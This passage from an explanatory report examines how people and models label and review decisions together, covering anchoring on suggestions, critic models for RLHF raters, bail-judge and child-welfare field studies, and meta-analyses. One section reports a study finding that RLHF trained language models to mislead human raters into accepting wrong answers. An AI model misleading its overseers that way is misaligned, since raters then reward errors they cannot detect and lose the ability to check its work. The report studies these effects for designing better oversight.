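|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates per race | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Average gap expected from chance | 26.7 points | 19.2 points | 13.7 points |
| Observed gap by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |

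In all three conditions, chance alone would produce gaps at least as large as those observed. It would also make the drop between the first and last conditions look statistically significant, because with 48 unbiased participants the expected drop is 13 points, more than three and a half times its standard error.

Daish and colleagues anticipated the objection. Before the study, they ran a simulation with artificial data and found no significant effect of the unequal numbers. That would be the right result for ordinary accuracy, or for gaps that keep their direction, because chance raises those as often as it lowers them, but it is hard to reconcile with the absolute gaps the study reports. The researchers reasonably chose absolute gaps because pilot tests showed that opposite biases in different participants could cancel out.

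The calculation doesn't rule out an effect of the charts. Someone who denies parole to nearly everyone will be right about half of each group and have a small gap, so chance gaps among real participants may be smaller than the table suggests. Some real bias could therefore be present. But we can't tell from the published gaps whether a difference came from the charts or from making more decisions.

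In the study, the average share of parole denials that were correct also rose, from 45.3 percent when people decided alone to 53.5 percent with recommendations and 62.8 percent with charts. The first figure is surprisingly low, because half of the candidates had reoffended, so a group that is right 60 percent of the time overall should also be right in more than half of its denials. The average may be low because some people denied parole to very few candidates or none, which is more likely with 8 decisions than with 32. This improvement could therefore also depend partly on the number of decisions.

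Repeating the experiment with the same number of decisions in each condition would settle the matter. With the existing data, the researchers could draw 8 balanced decisions per participant from each condition and compare those.

Banks can make the same mistake when they compare loan officers. Suppose every officer approves 60 percent of both men and women on average. The gap between the two approval rates will typically be about 17 points for an officer who has handled 10 applications from each sex, and about 6 points for one who has handled 100 from each, so ranking officers by the size of the gap would tend to put the newest at the top.

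Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that common measures of differences between groups all have this upward bias. They correct for it by taking the variance of the groups' results (the average squared distance from their mean) and subtracting the part that chance would produce. When they applied a version of this correction to a model trained on the Adult dataset, apparent differences between races and age groups in the share of high earners it identified were no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

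The same idea works on the parole data. For unbiased participants who judge four candidates of each race, the squared gap should average 0.120. The value calculated from the published average and spread is also 0.266² + 0.221² = 0.120, so no gap remains after subtracting the amount expected from chance. In the other two conditions, the observed values of 0.043 and 0.022 are below the 0.060 and 0.030 expected from chance.

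## Using a language model as the second labeller

A classifier that learns from the officer's labels also learns the officer's stricter limit for women. A large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text, can label a case without any of the officer's labels. A bank could give it the credit policy and an application and ask for "approve" or "refuse" with reasons. Without the officer's labels, it couldn't copy the officer's limit, so it might answer "approve" when the officer refuses applicant D. But its answers would reflect biases from its own training, and every officer who used it would be exposed to the same biases.

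### What a language model changes

A language model works from written instructions, so it can challenge the first label on the first day, unlike the model in skeptical learning.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares human coders with models that label from written codebooks. On texts where the models disagreed strongly with each other, agreement between experts was 60 percent, down from 93 percent. A designer could also run several models over the cases before labelling begins and use their disagreements to find where the guidelines are unclear or the cases are hard.

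A language model can also produce a written argument for its label, and the argument may read just as well when the label is wrong. Part of the reason may be reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards highly rated ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. RLHF didn't make the models better at the tasks, but it raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24.1 percent on reading questions and 18.3 percent on programming tasks.

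The model's stated confidence is only a moderate guide to its mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Anthropic's Sonnet scored 0.73 and Google's Gemini 0.68. A doubt score that relied on these confidences would often challenge correct labels.

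### Three orders of work

The person and the model can label in three different orders, and each order hides different errors.

| | Model first | Person first | Both blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | The model labels every case | The person labels every case | Each labels every case without seeing the other's answer |
| Step 2 | A filter picks out the doubtful labels | The model labels the same cases and objects where it disagrees | Software accepts the labels that match |
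| Step 3 | A person checks the doubtful ones | The person keeps or changes the label | A third party decides the rest |
| Hidden errors | The model's confident mistakes, and doubtful ones that the person lets through | Mistakes that both make, and correct labels that the person gives up | Mistakes that both make |

In the system Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) built for *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels*, a language model first labels each text and explains its choice. A separate program, the verifier, scores each label using 150 features of the text, the label and the explanation, and people relabel the cases with the lowest scores. The verifier was better at finding wrong labels than a standard measure based on the model's own probabilities. Tavakoli and Zamani (2025), in *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, used a simpler filter that sends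 a case to a person when confidence is low or two models disagree, which cut human effort by up to 45 percent. With either filter, the labels that pass are recorded without a person reading them, so a bank would need random spot checks like BRIDGET's.

Wang and colleagues also tested what the person should see when relabelling. According to a summary of the study published by the company Megagon Labs, participants were more accurate with the model's label when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Adding the model's explanation didn't reduce the harm from wrong labels. The verifier selects labels that are likely to be wrong, so the more accurately it selects them, the stronger the case for hiding the model's label from the person who rechecks the file.

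*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker, shows annotators the model's output only after they have given their own labels. An expert then settles the disagreements. The model produced some correct labels that people had missed, such as "vegetarian" for an Italian remark that something didn't look vegetarian.

Many objections are false alarms, though. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes an audit of published answers to cybersecurity test questions, which flagged a question when at least half of the models agreed on an answer that differed from the published one. An automatic verifier confirmed only 23.8 percent of the flags as labelling mistakes. At that rate, an annotator would have to consider about four objections for each mistake found.

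Blind labelling keeps the person and the model from influencing each other's labels, and whoever settles their disagreements can also work without knowing which label came from which. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), three psychology experts reviewed 101 texts on which a model and the original human labels disagreed. They saw the two labels in random order, without knowing which was the model's, and their choices split almost evenly between the two sources. Always accepting the human label, or always the model's, would have contradicted the experts on about half of these texts.

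Blind labelling has the drawback of being slower. In a small test in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators first corrected a model's emotion and sentiment labels, then labelled without seeing the model's labels. Labelling blind took about 50 percent longer, and agreement fell only slightly.

Replacing the person with another language model would be cheaper, but the two models may make the same mistakes. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (2026), agreement between two AI coders was above 0.85 on every dataset and label, but their F1 score against the reference labels averaged only 0.68. Shi and colleagues found that errors had a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, compared with 0.41 between people and a model. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) therefore keeps people in the process. Two models label independently, and where they conflict, people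 see both outputs instead of a single suggestion to accept. Mistakes that the models share still get through because they don't produce a conflict for people to review.

### What suggestions do to speed and labels

In many projects, people see a model's suggestion on every case, not just the doubtful ones. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this with 410 online annotators. The main task was to label what motivated the speaker in 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid and vaccination, using 20 labels such as "Family & Friends". Five people labelled each excerpt, either alone or with suggestions from GPT-4.

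| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five annotators also gave | 40% | 81 to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five also gave | 8% | 28 to 38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score against the majority label | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts labelled "Basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

The ranges cover three ways of presenting the suggestions, including one that disclosed that they came from AI. The suggestions didn't save time, although annotators who received them also had to rate their helpfulness, which may account for some of the delay. These annotators felt more confident and did no worse on questions that tested their basic understanding of the task.

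GPT-4's labels were identical in both columns, so its score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 only because the human labels changed. A company that tested GPT-4 against the assisted labels would be partly comparing the model with itself. The shift in "Basing decisions on data" could also change a conclusion about the public, because that label moved from the rarest personal motive for vaccination to a tie for second place.

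The experiment doesn't show that the assisted labels were worse. Annotators working alone often disagreed about these excerpts, and some of GPT-4's suggestions may have been themes they had missed. To find out which labels were better, somebody would have to compare both sets with careful expert judgements made without the suggestions.

Later studies also found that suggestions make annotators' labels more alike. Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) had the same people annotate first without a language model and then by correcting its labels. They agreed much more in the second round, and the frequency and combinations of labels changed. Practice may explain some of the extra agreement.

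*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* reports a pilot study in which 18 annotators marked where events in ambiguous videos began and ended, and whether the events were normal. Suggestions from an image-recognition model cut the average time by 23 percent and made annotators more consistent with each other. But their labels were only about as close to a human consensus as without the suggestions, so they were no more accurate by that measure. The study balanced the order of assisted and unassisted work, so order can't easily explain the result.

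Suggestions also saved time in other projects. In *AnnoABSA* (2026), a small test of a tool for labelling opinions in text, they cut the time per example from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds. Campos and colleagues (2026) report in *CitiLink-Minutes* that a model saved about two hours per document by filling in factual details from council minutes. Suggestions probably help most when entering the answer takes longer than checking it. Schroeder's annotators had to read and interpret the whole excerpt with or without a suggestion. A loan officer might save time if a model copied the income and debts from an application, but would still have to do just as much reading to judge whether a new business will survive.

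### How a shared suggestion inflates agreement

Anchoring means following the first answer one sees. When two annotators see the same suggestion, anchoring can make them agree more without making them more accurate.

Suppose two annotators label 100 posts as hateful or not, and half of the posts are hateful. Working alone, each annotator labels 80 percent of them correctly, and their errors are independent and equally likely in both directions. A model then suggests a label for every post and is wrong on 20. Each annotator accepts the suggestion without checking it on a random 60 percent of the posts and judges the rest as before.

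Where the suggestion is right, each annotator's accuracy rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 92 percent. Where it is wrong, accuracy falls to 0.4 × 0.8 = 32 percent. The number of posts on which both annotators are wrong is therefore

80 × 0.08² + 20 × 0.68² = 0.5 + 9.2 ≈ 10

| | Blind | With suggestions | Accepting every suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each annotator | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Posts on which they agree | 68 | 80 | 100 |
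| Kappa (agreement beyond chance) | 0.36 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Posts on which both are wrong | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Model's apparent accuracy, scored against one annotator | 68% | 87% | 100% |

The annotators' accuracy has not changed, but a project manager who looked only at kappa would think their work had improved. The model's apparent accuracy has also risen from 68 to 87 percent, although its true accuracy is 80 percent throughout.

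Anchoring also weakens any later check that relies on disagreement. If an expert correctly settles every dispute, the blind annotators send the expert 32 posts and end up with 4 wrong labels, while with suggestions they send 20 posts and end up with 10 wrong labels. The expert has less work because the annotators share mistakes that would otherwise have caused disputes.

The same suggestions make better annotators less accurate. If each annotator labels 90 percent of the posts correctly when working alone, seeing the suggestions lowers that to 84 percent, while agreement between annotators still rises from 82 to about 85 percent.

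A small study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) found a similar narrowing in scientific reviewing. Four people who rated a conference paper using the same AI-written critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only four ratings in each set, the difference could easily be chance, but an editor looking at the AI-assisted ratings would see a consensus that might have come from the shared critique.

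A designer can measure anchoring by having people relabel a random sample without suggestions. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) proposes this for a project in which models flagged doubtful labels in a language test and highlighted possible answers. People then decided independently, and two out of three had to agree. Reviewing some cases again without the highlights would show how much the highlights had influenced people's decisions, and reviewing some unflagged cases would show how many errors the models had missed.

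### Model critics for people who rate answers

In RLHF, the label is a person's rating of a model's answer, and the model learns from these ratings. If a rater misses a mistake, training may reward it. One way to reduce this risk is to give the rater a critic, a second model that points out problems in the answer.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early version of this approach from OpenAI. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and wrote a description of each one. They then ranked several critiques of the code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write the kind the contractors preferred.

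CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took around 50 minutes per example. But it also reported many more bugs that didn't exist. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating several critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

predicted human rating + weight × number of passages criticised

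A higher weight favours longer critiques, which find more real bugs and invent more false ones.

Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones, though still more false ones than people working unaided. They often deleted comments but seldom added any. They were therefore mainly filtering the model's list, as one would expect when the model goes first, and bugs the model missed would probably go unreported.

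CriticGPT also reviewed answers of all kinds that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person who checked the answer with its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24 percent of cases. Without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating that much for only 6 percent of "flawless" answers. The gap overstates the critic's contribution, because the 24 percent covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. Some raters may also have lowered a rating only because the criticism sounded convincing.

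### Giving raters evidence instead of a verdict

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that 80 crowdworkers relied too much on a model's explanations when the explanations were wrong. Two years later, it is still difficult to help raters without making them repeat the model's mistakes.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried to solve this by controlling which cases people rated and what they saw. The task was to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of usable verdicts that matched the most common one. If confidence was 0.62 or lower, people decided by majority vote.

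| Who decided | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 least certain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall, but they still helped because they labelled 71.3 percent of the 280 uncertain sentences correctly, compared with 60.5 percent for the AI. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the result looks slightly better than it would on new sentences.

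They also compared nine kinds of help on the uncertain sentences. Search results with selected quotations worked best. This evidence raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent when the AI's verdict was right, and didn't lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86 percent when the AI was right, but significantly lowered it when the AI was wrong.

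Some of the final gain, from 89.3 to 91.3 percent, may have come from practice. The raters who saw evidence could have taken part in earlier rounds, while the unassisted ratings came from the first round. In a later round, practised raters working without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3 percent. By then, evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. A bank should therefore retest the assistance it gives officers as they gain experience.

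Shi and colleagues tried to extend this work to 3,957 items from eight datasets, covering tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. They collected ratings from 416 people and used the most common answer among three raters. Unassisted people were right on 62.5 percent of the items and Sonnet on 65.3 percent. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 percent, so a perfect method of choosing between them would have reached 78.0 percent.

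Much less of that potential remained when a model assisted people. One version of the assistance showed Sonnet's three best answers in random order, each with a short reason. In another, Gemini split the task into parts, suggested answers where it was confident and left the rest to the person.

| | Sonnet's three answers | Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| People's overall accuracy, without and with help | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
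| Change where the model alone was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| People's accuracy where the model alone was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. Their accuracy at recognising detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7 percent to 81.2 percent with Sonnet's help and to 84.9 percent with Gemini's. Listing the answers in random order didn't make people consider the alternatives carefully. On a test of deception, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another listed answer was right, only 11 percent of those who picked from the list chose the right one. The researchers caution that these comparisons don't prove the assistance caused the differences.

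Choosing between the two answers afterwards didn't recover the loss. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and other settings. Even with the best selection rule for each, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of whichever party was better alone. Jain and colleagues' success with low-confidence cases therefore may not carry over to other tasks, especially if the model is often confident and wrong. Shi and colleagues suggest asking for the person's judgement before showing any advice, but didn't test it.

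Prose arguments can still help when the reader can check them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. When people saw only the model's answer, they accepted 62.5 percent of its correct answers and correctly answered 27.5 percent of the questions it got wrong. When they also saw its explanation, those figures rose to 89.2 and 47.5 percent, and their overall accuracy was 72.5 percent, compared with 60 percent for the model alone.

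The explanations may have worked because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the text. A reader can't determine from a loan file whether the applicant will default.

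## Testing the arrangement on real people

Researchers have tested most shared-labelling systems on simulated users. These programs answer every challenge immediately and never tire of the questions. Designers can make them careless or stubborn, as FRANK's researchers did, but the designers decide how careless or stubborn, so the tests can't show how real officers would behave.

Four kinds of behaviour are hard to simulate. An officer whom the model has contradicted ten times in a morning may get annoyed and start rejecting challenges without reading them. A tired officer may ignore them. Others may defer to the model because agreeing is easier to defend. An officer may also reject challenges strategically, since rejecting everything for a month worsens the model's track record and leads to fewer challenges afterwards.

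### What to measure

An acceptance rate alone can mislead, so a bank that tries out an arrangement on its own officers should record at least these figures.

| Measure | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of correct challenges that officers accept | Stubbornness or inattention |
| Share of incorrect challenges that officers accept | Deference |
| Share of challenges without an answer | Annoyance, fatigue or bad timing |
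| Accuracy of first labels, with and without the prospect of a challenge | Whether officers change how they work |
| Accuracy of final labels | Whether the arrangement helps |
| Spread of these figures between officers | Whether the average hides good and bad performers |
| The same figures for each group of applicants | Unequal treatment |

Unanswered challenges are easy to overlook. The selective officer described earlier raised accuracy from 75 to 86 percent by judging challenges well. If half of the challenges went unanswered at random, accuracy would reach only 80.5 percent.

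The bank has to measure accuracy against labels that neither the officer nor the model controls, such as the blind second opinions suggested earlier. The sample should include some files on which the officer and the model agreed. The bank also needs to know how the officer and the model each perform alone, since an arrangement can do better than the officer and still do worse than the model.

### Four weeks with the Trento students

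Bontempelli and colleagues' 2025 field study tested skeptical learning on students at the University of Trento, who answered the challenges themselves. Of the 77 students who installed the phone app, 58 supplied sensor data and answers. Each had a separate Gaussian-process model for predicting the student's location.

In the first week, the app sent the student a question about their location every 30 minutes, and the model learned from every answer without challenging any. In the second and third weeks, the questions continued, and at 7 p.m. the app also sent the day's challenges, in which the student could accept the model's label or choose another location. In the fourth week, the app listed its predictions each evening for the student to mark the wrong ones. Students who completed at least 75 percent of the questions earned €30, and three of the most active won €100.

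On most days, more than half of the challenges went unanswered. Some never arrived because the phone was offline, and others expired after 12 hours. The students who answered mostly kept their first label.

| Reply to the challenge | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Accepted the model's label | 25% |
| Repeated the first label | 60% |
| Gave a third label | 15% |

Even if students had answered half of the challenges, only about 20 in every 100 would have changed a label.

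Challenging the students didn't raise the models' F1 scores, which overlapped with those of a version that never challenged anyone. But the researchers calculated F1 against the students' own labels, so a student who insisted on a wrong location counted as right. The result shows that challenges didn't help the models predict the students' answers, but not whether they made those answers more accurate. The paper notes that GPS could supply an independent location for the university and the main home, and comparing the repeated labels with GPS would help settle the question.

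Bontempelli and colleagues offer several explanations. The students may have been reliable, because the study was short and asked about only one thing, and skeptical learning helps little when users are reliable. Missing sensor readings and missing answers also weakened the models. Some students may have found the contradictions frustrating and consistently rejected them.

The first explanation fits poorly with the older Trento data, in which most students made frequent mistakes, though those were different students. The formula for challenging may also be part of the cause, since it lets the model challenge a label on weak evidence.

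The last week looks more encouraging, with students rating 76 percent of the predictions as correct on average. However, they had to mark the mistakes in a list of about 30 predictions, so a student who skimmed the list approved most of it. Students also left more than half of these lists unanswered. Because students spend so much time at home, a model can do fairly well by predicting "home".

The sample was narrow, since all 42 students who gave their details came from the same computer science department and 90 percent were men. The number of students supplying sensor data fell from 48 in the first week to 37 in the last, and those who left may have been the ones most annoyed by the questions. Every student received challenges, so the study can't show whether challenges drove people away or made them more careful with their first answers.

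### Judges who can overrule a risk score

Courts provide larger field tests, although judges see a risk score before they decide, while a challenge comes afterwards. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment. This score uses age and criminal history, but not race or sex, to estimate whether a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. A formula then turns the score into a recommendation to require cash bail or to release the defendant without it.

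*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 of these cases. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial in Utah, with 9,855 cases, in which judges decided from paper files without a hearing.

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation, score hidden | 70% | 42% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation, score visible | 76% | 48% |
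| Usual disagreement | Score harsher than judge | Judge harsher than score |

The share of decisions that matched a fixed formula rose by about six points in both places, which is a rough sign of greater consistency. Judges still departed from the formula in a quarter to a half of the cases.

Whether they decided better is harder to establish, because the selective labels problem hides how defendants who had to post bail would have behaved without it. Random assignment gets around part of this problem. A judge can go wrong by releasing someone who then offends or by demanding bail from someone who would have behaved. The second number equals everyone who would have behaved, minus those whom the judge released and who did behave. The total is unknown, but it should be about the same whether or not the judge saw the score, so it cancels out of the comparison:

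change in wrong decisions = change in releases that ended badly − change in releases that ended well

A bank could do the same by switching challenges on for a random half of its files, then counting defaults and repaid loans in each half. Applicants must not know which half they are in, and the loan terms must be the same in both, or applicants' behaviour could differ for reasons other than the challenges.

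In Dane County, seeing the score made no significant difference to the judges' accuracy, overall or for white, non-white, male or female defendants. Following the score automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, especially for non-white defendants. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first analysis of the trial, also suggested that the recommendations might be harsher than necessary. These are interim results from about 40 percent of the enrolled cases.

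In Utah's raw counts, by contrast, judges released 18.3 percent of defendants without cash bail when they couldn't see the score and 23.6 percent when they could. For every 1,000 defendants, showing judges the score added about 44 releases that weren't followed by a new arrest within two years and about 8 that were. By the formula, wrong decisions fell by about 36 per 1,000.

That treats both mistakes as equally serious. If a new offence does more than about five times as much harm as unnecessary bail, the same figures mean the change was for the worse. The judges may also have just become more lenient, without getting better at predicting which defendants would be arrested again. About 16 percent of the extra releases ended in a new arrest, compared with 12 percent of releases by judges who hadn't seen the score.

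### When most overrides do harm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, separated judges' strictness from their skill. They studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, where the judges always saw a risk score. The judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain.

The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, the researchers estimated how many of the 80 percent with the lowest scores would have missed court or been arrested again. Some of those people had stayed in jail, so their behaviour was unknown. But the rota assigned cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore plot misconduct against release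 rates and extend the line to a judge who released everyone.

At the judges' existing release rates, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, a 15 percent increase. After allowing for chance, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, 10 percent did better, and 69 percent did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random.

The differences between judges seem to reflect skill, because their performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64. Strong and weak judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, so a bank can't find its best officers by counting overrides. It would have to check the overrides against independent labels.

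Weak judges were also less consistent. After hearing a case in which somebody on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. Similarly, the loan officers grew stricter after a run of approvals.

About a third of the judges produced smaller gaps than the algorithm between white and non-white defendants with the same risk of misconduct. More accurate judges also tended to be fairer. In a survey, the weak judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the strong ones put more on mental health, substance abuse and money.

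These results seem to contradict those from Dane County, where the score alone was less accurate than the judge, but the two studies measured accuracy differently. The Dane County analysis counts a harsh recommendation as a mistake if the defendant would have behaved, whereas Angelova and colleagues removed differences in strictness and compared only how well each party ranked defendants by risk. The tools also differed, since the city had developed its score on its own defendants, while the Public Safety Assessment uses the same scoring everywhere.

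In courts, overrides have both widened and narrowed gaps between groups. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites a study from Kentucky in which judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, which increased racial disparities. In Virginia, following a risk tool would have lengthened young people's sentences, but judges avoided some of that harm by departing from it. A bank should therefore break down its officers' vetoes by group as well as checking the model's predictions.

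### Child-welfare screeners and wrong scores

The software fault in the Allegheny Family Screening Tool let researchers see whether people notice when a model is wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) examined 11,802 reports of possible child neglect or abuse from before and after the tool's launch in August 2016. They recalculated the scores that staff should have seen and compared them with the scores staff were shown.

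| Reports | Share that staff chose to investigate |
|---|---|
| All reports displayed as mandatory investigations | 66% |
| Reports displayed as mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, all others | About 30% |

Staff were good at spotting scores that were too low, but less good at spotting scores that were too high. Among reports that should have been mandatory, they investigated about the same share however far the displayed score fell short. When a score that was too high wrongly flagged a family, they still investigated 57 percent of the time, though this was lower than the rate for mandatory reports in general.

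The recalculated score is only another prediction, so matching it doesn't prove that staff were right. The results of the home visits are better evidence. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the rest.

The tool also made decisions follow risk more consistently. Staff investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after the launch, but the share rose from 58 to 71 percent among reports that qualified as mandatory. Investigation rates fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Rates for the highest-risk reports didn't vary with neighbourhood poverty.

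De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff did well because they had listened to the call and could open the original records, which were correct even when the tool misread them. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score might not do as well. The fault wasn't a planned experiment, and most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. Still, a bank could recreate these conditions by giving officers the payslips and bank statements along with the model's label, and by having new officers label some files without the model.

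### Umpires under Hawk-Eye review

Professional tennis has used the opposite arrangement since 2006, with the machine overruling the person. Officials call a ball in or out without help. If a player disputes the call, a screen in the stadium shows where the Hawk-Eye camera system located the bounce, and that result replaces a wrong call.

In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) compared officials' first calls in 109 men's tennis matches without Hawk-Eye review and 589 with it. Unlike a bank, they had a record of the correct answer for every decision. Hawk-Eye measures where the ball lands with an average error of 3.6 mm, and some tournaments were already using it to record landing points before players could challenge calls.

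| Where the ball landed | Officials' mistake | Change in error rate under review |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 mm outside the line | Called it in | +8.6 points |
| Up to 20 mm inside the line | Called it out | −4.1 points |
| Within 100 mm of the line on either side | Either | −1.1 points, possibly chance |

Officials changed which mistakes they made once a machine could correct them, but they didn't become careless. This is probably because correcting an "in" call has different consequences from correcting an "out" call. When Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call during a rally, the point is over. A wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and either choice can start another argument. The umpire can avoid this by calling a doubtful ball in.

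Reversals also affected later calls in the same match. For balls within 20 mm of the line, officials were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call "in" after Hawk-Eye had overturned an "out" call than after it had upheld one. Two balls landing in the same spot could get different calls because of an earlier correction.

Tournaments didn't adopt review at random, which makes the evidence less certain. When the researchers compared only events observed both with and without review, the shift was about 30 percent smaller and could have been due to chance. They cite two 2026 studies that found similar adjustments by umpires under Major League Baseball's new challenge system for balls and strikes.

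A loan officer could react in the same way. If withdrawing an approval means an awkward call to a customer, while reversing a refusal pleases everyone, the officer may start refusing doubtful applicants. Fewer approvals would then face a challenge, and the acceptance figures might look better. A simulated user with fixed habits would not show this change, and the bank would notice it only by comparing first labels with those from files exempt from challenges.

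### Averages across experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) does the same for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The figures below are standardised differences, which divide the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

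| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Two reviews with almost no studies in common both found that people and AI together usually did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The last comparison in the 2026 review uses only 171 of its 1,955 results, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers' own checks of the AI agents' work were also small.

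Results differed widely between the experiments behind these averages, and a particular bank couldn't predict its own results from the reviews. The reviews do suggest where to look for the causes of these differences.

### Why results differ between tasks

In the 2024 review, combinations of people and AI did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (+0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks.

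| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding when the AI is wrong.

It also matters whether the person has useful information that the model lacks. The Allegheny staff had the call and the correct records. The bail judges had extra facts too, but the weak judges gave too much weight to details that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address.

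The kind of question affects which way people err. Automation bias can make them overlook a problem that the machine hasn't flagged or act on a flag that is wrong. Algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency, makes them disregard a useful system after seeing it make mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly studied automation bias using questions whose answers a person could in principle find, such as what is wrong with an engine or a patient. Studies of algorithm aversion have mostly used forecasts, where even the best system is often wrong. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, cites one laboratory study in which people changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

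Because lending is a forecast, a bank might expect people to trust the model too little rather than too much. Too little trust can also occur in diagnosis, as in the London breast-screening study, where the arbiters rejected many correct AI flags. Time pressure and complex tasks can make people more likely to follow the machine, while having to answer for the decision makes them less likely to follow it blindly.

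Fear of blame may also lead people to accept a recommendation. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail cases in which only some judges' decisions came with an algorithmic recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, probably because a judge who follows a recommendation has less to fear if the defendant offends. An officer may likewise accept a challenge to avoid blame. A bank could test this by checking whether officers accept challenges less often when the final label carries only their name.

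A better model can also make people less attentive. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters who worked with lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance. This effect came from the more experienced recruiters. A bank that upgrades its model should therefore measure its officers' responses again, because figures from the old model may no longer apply.

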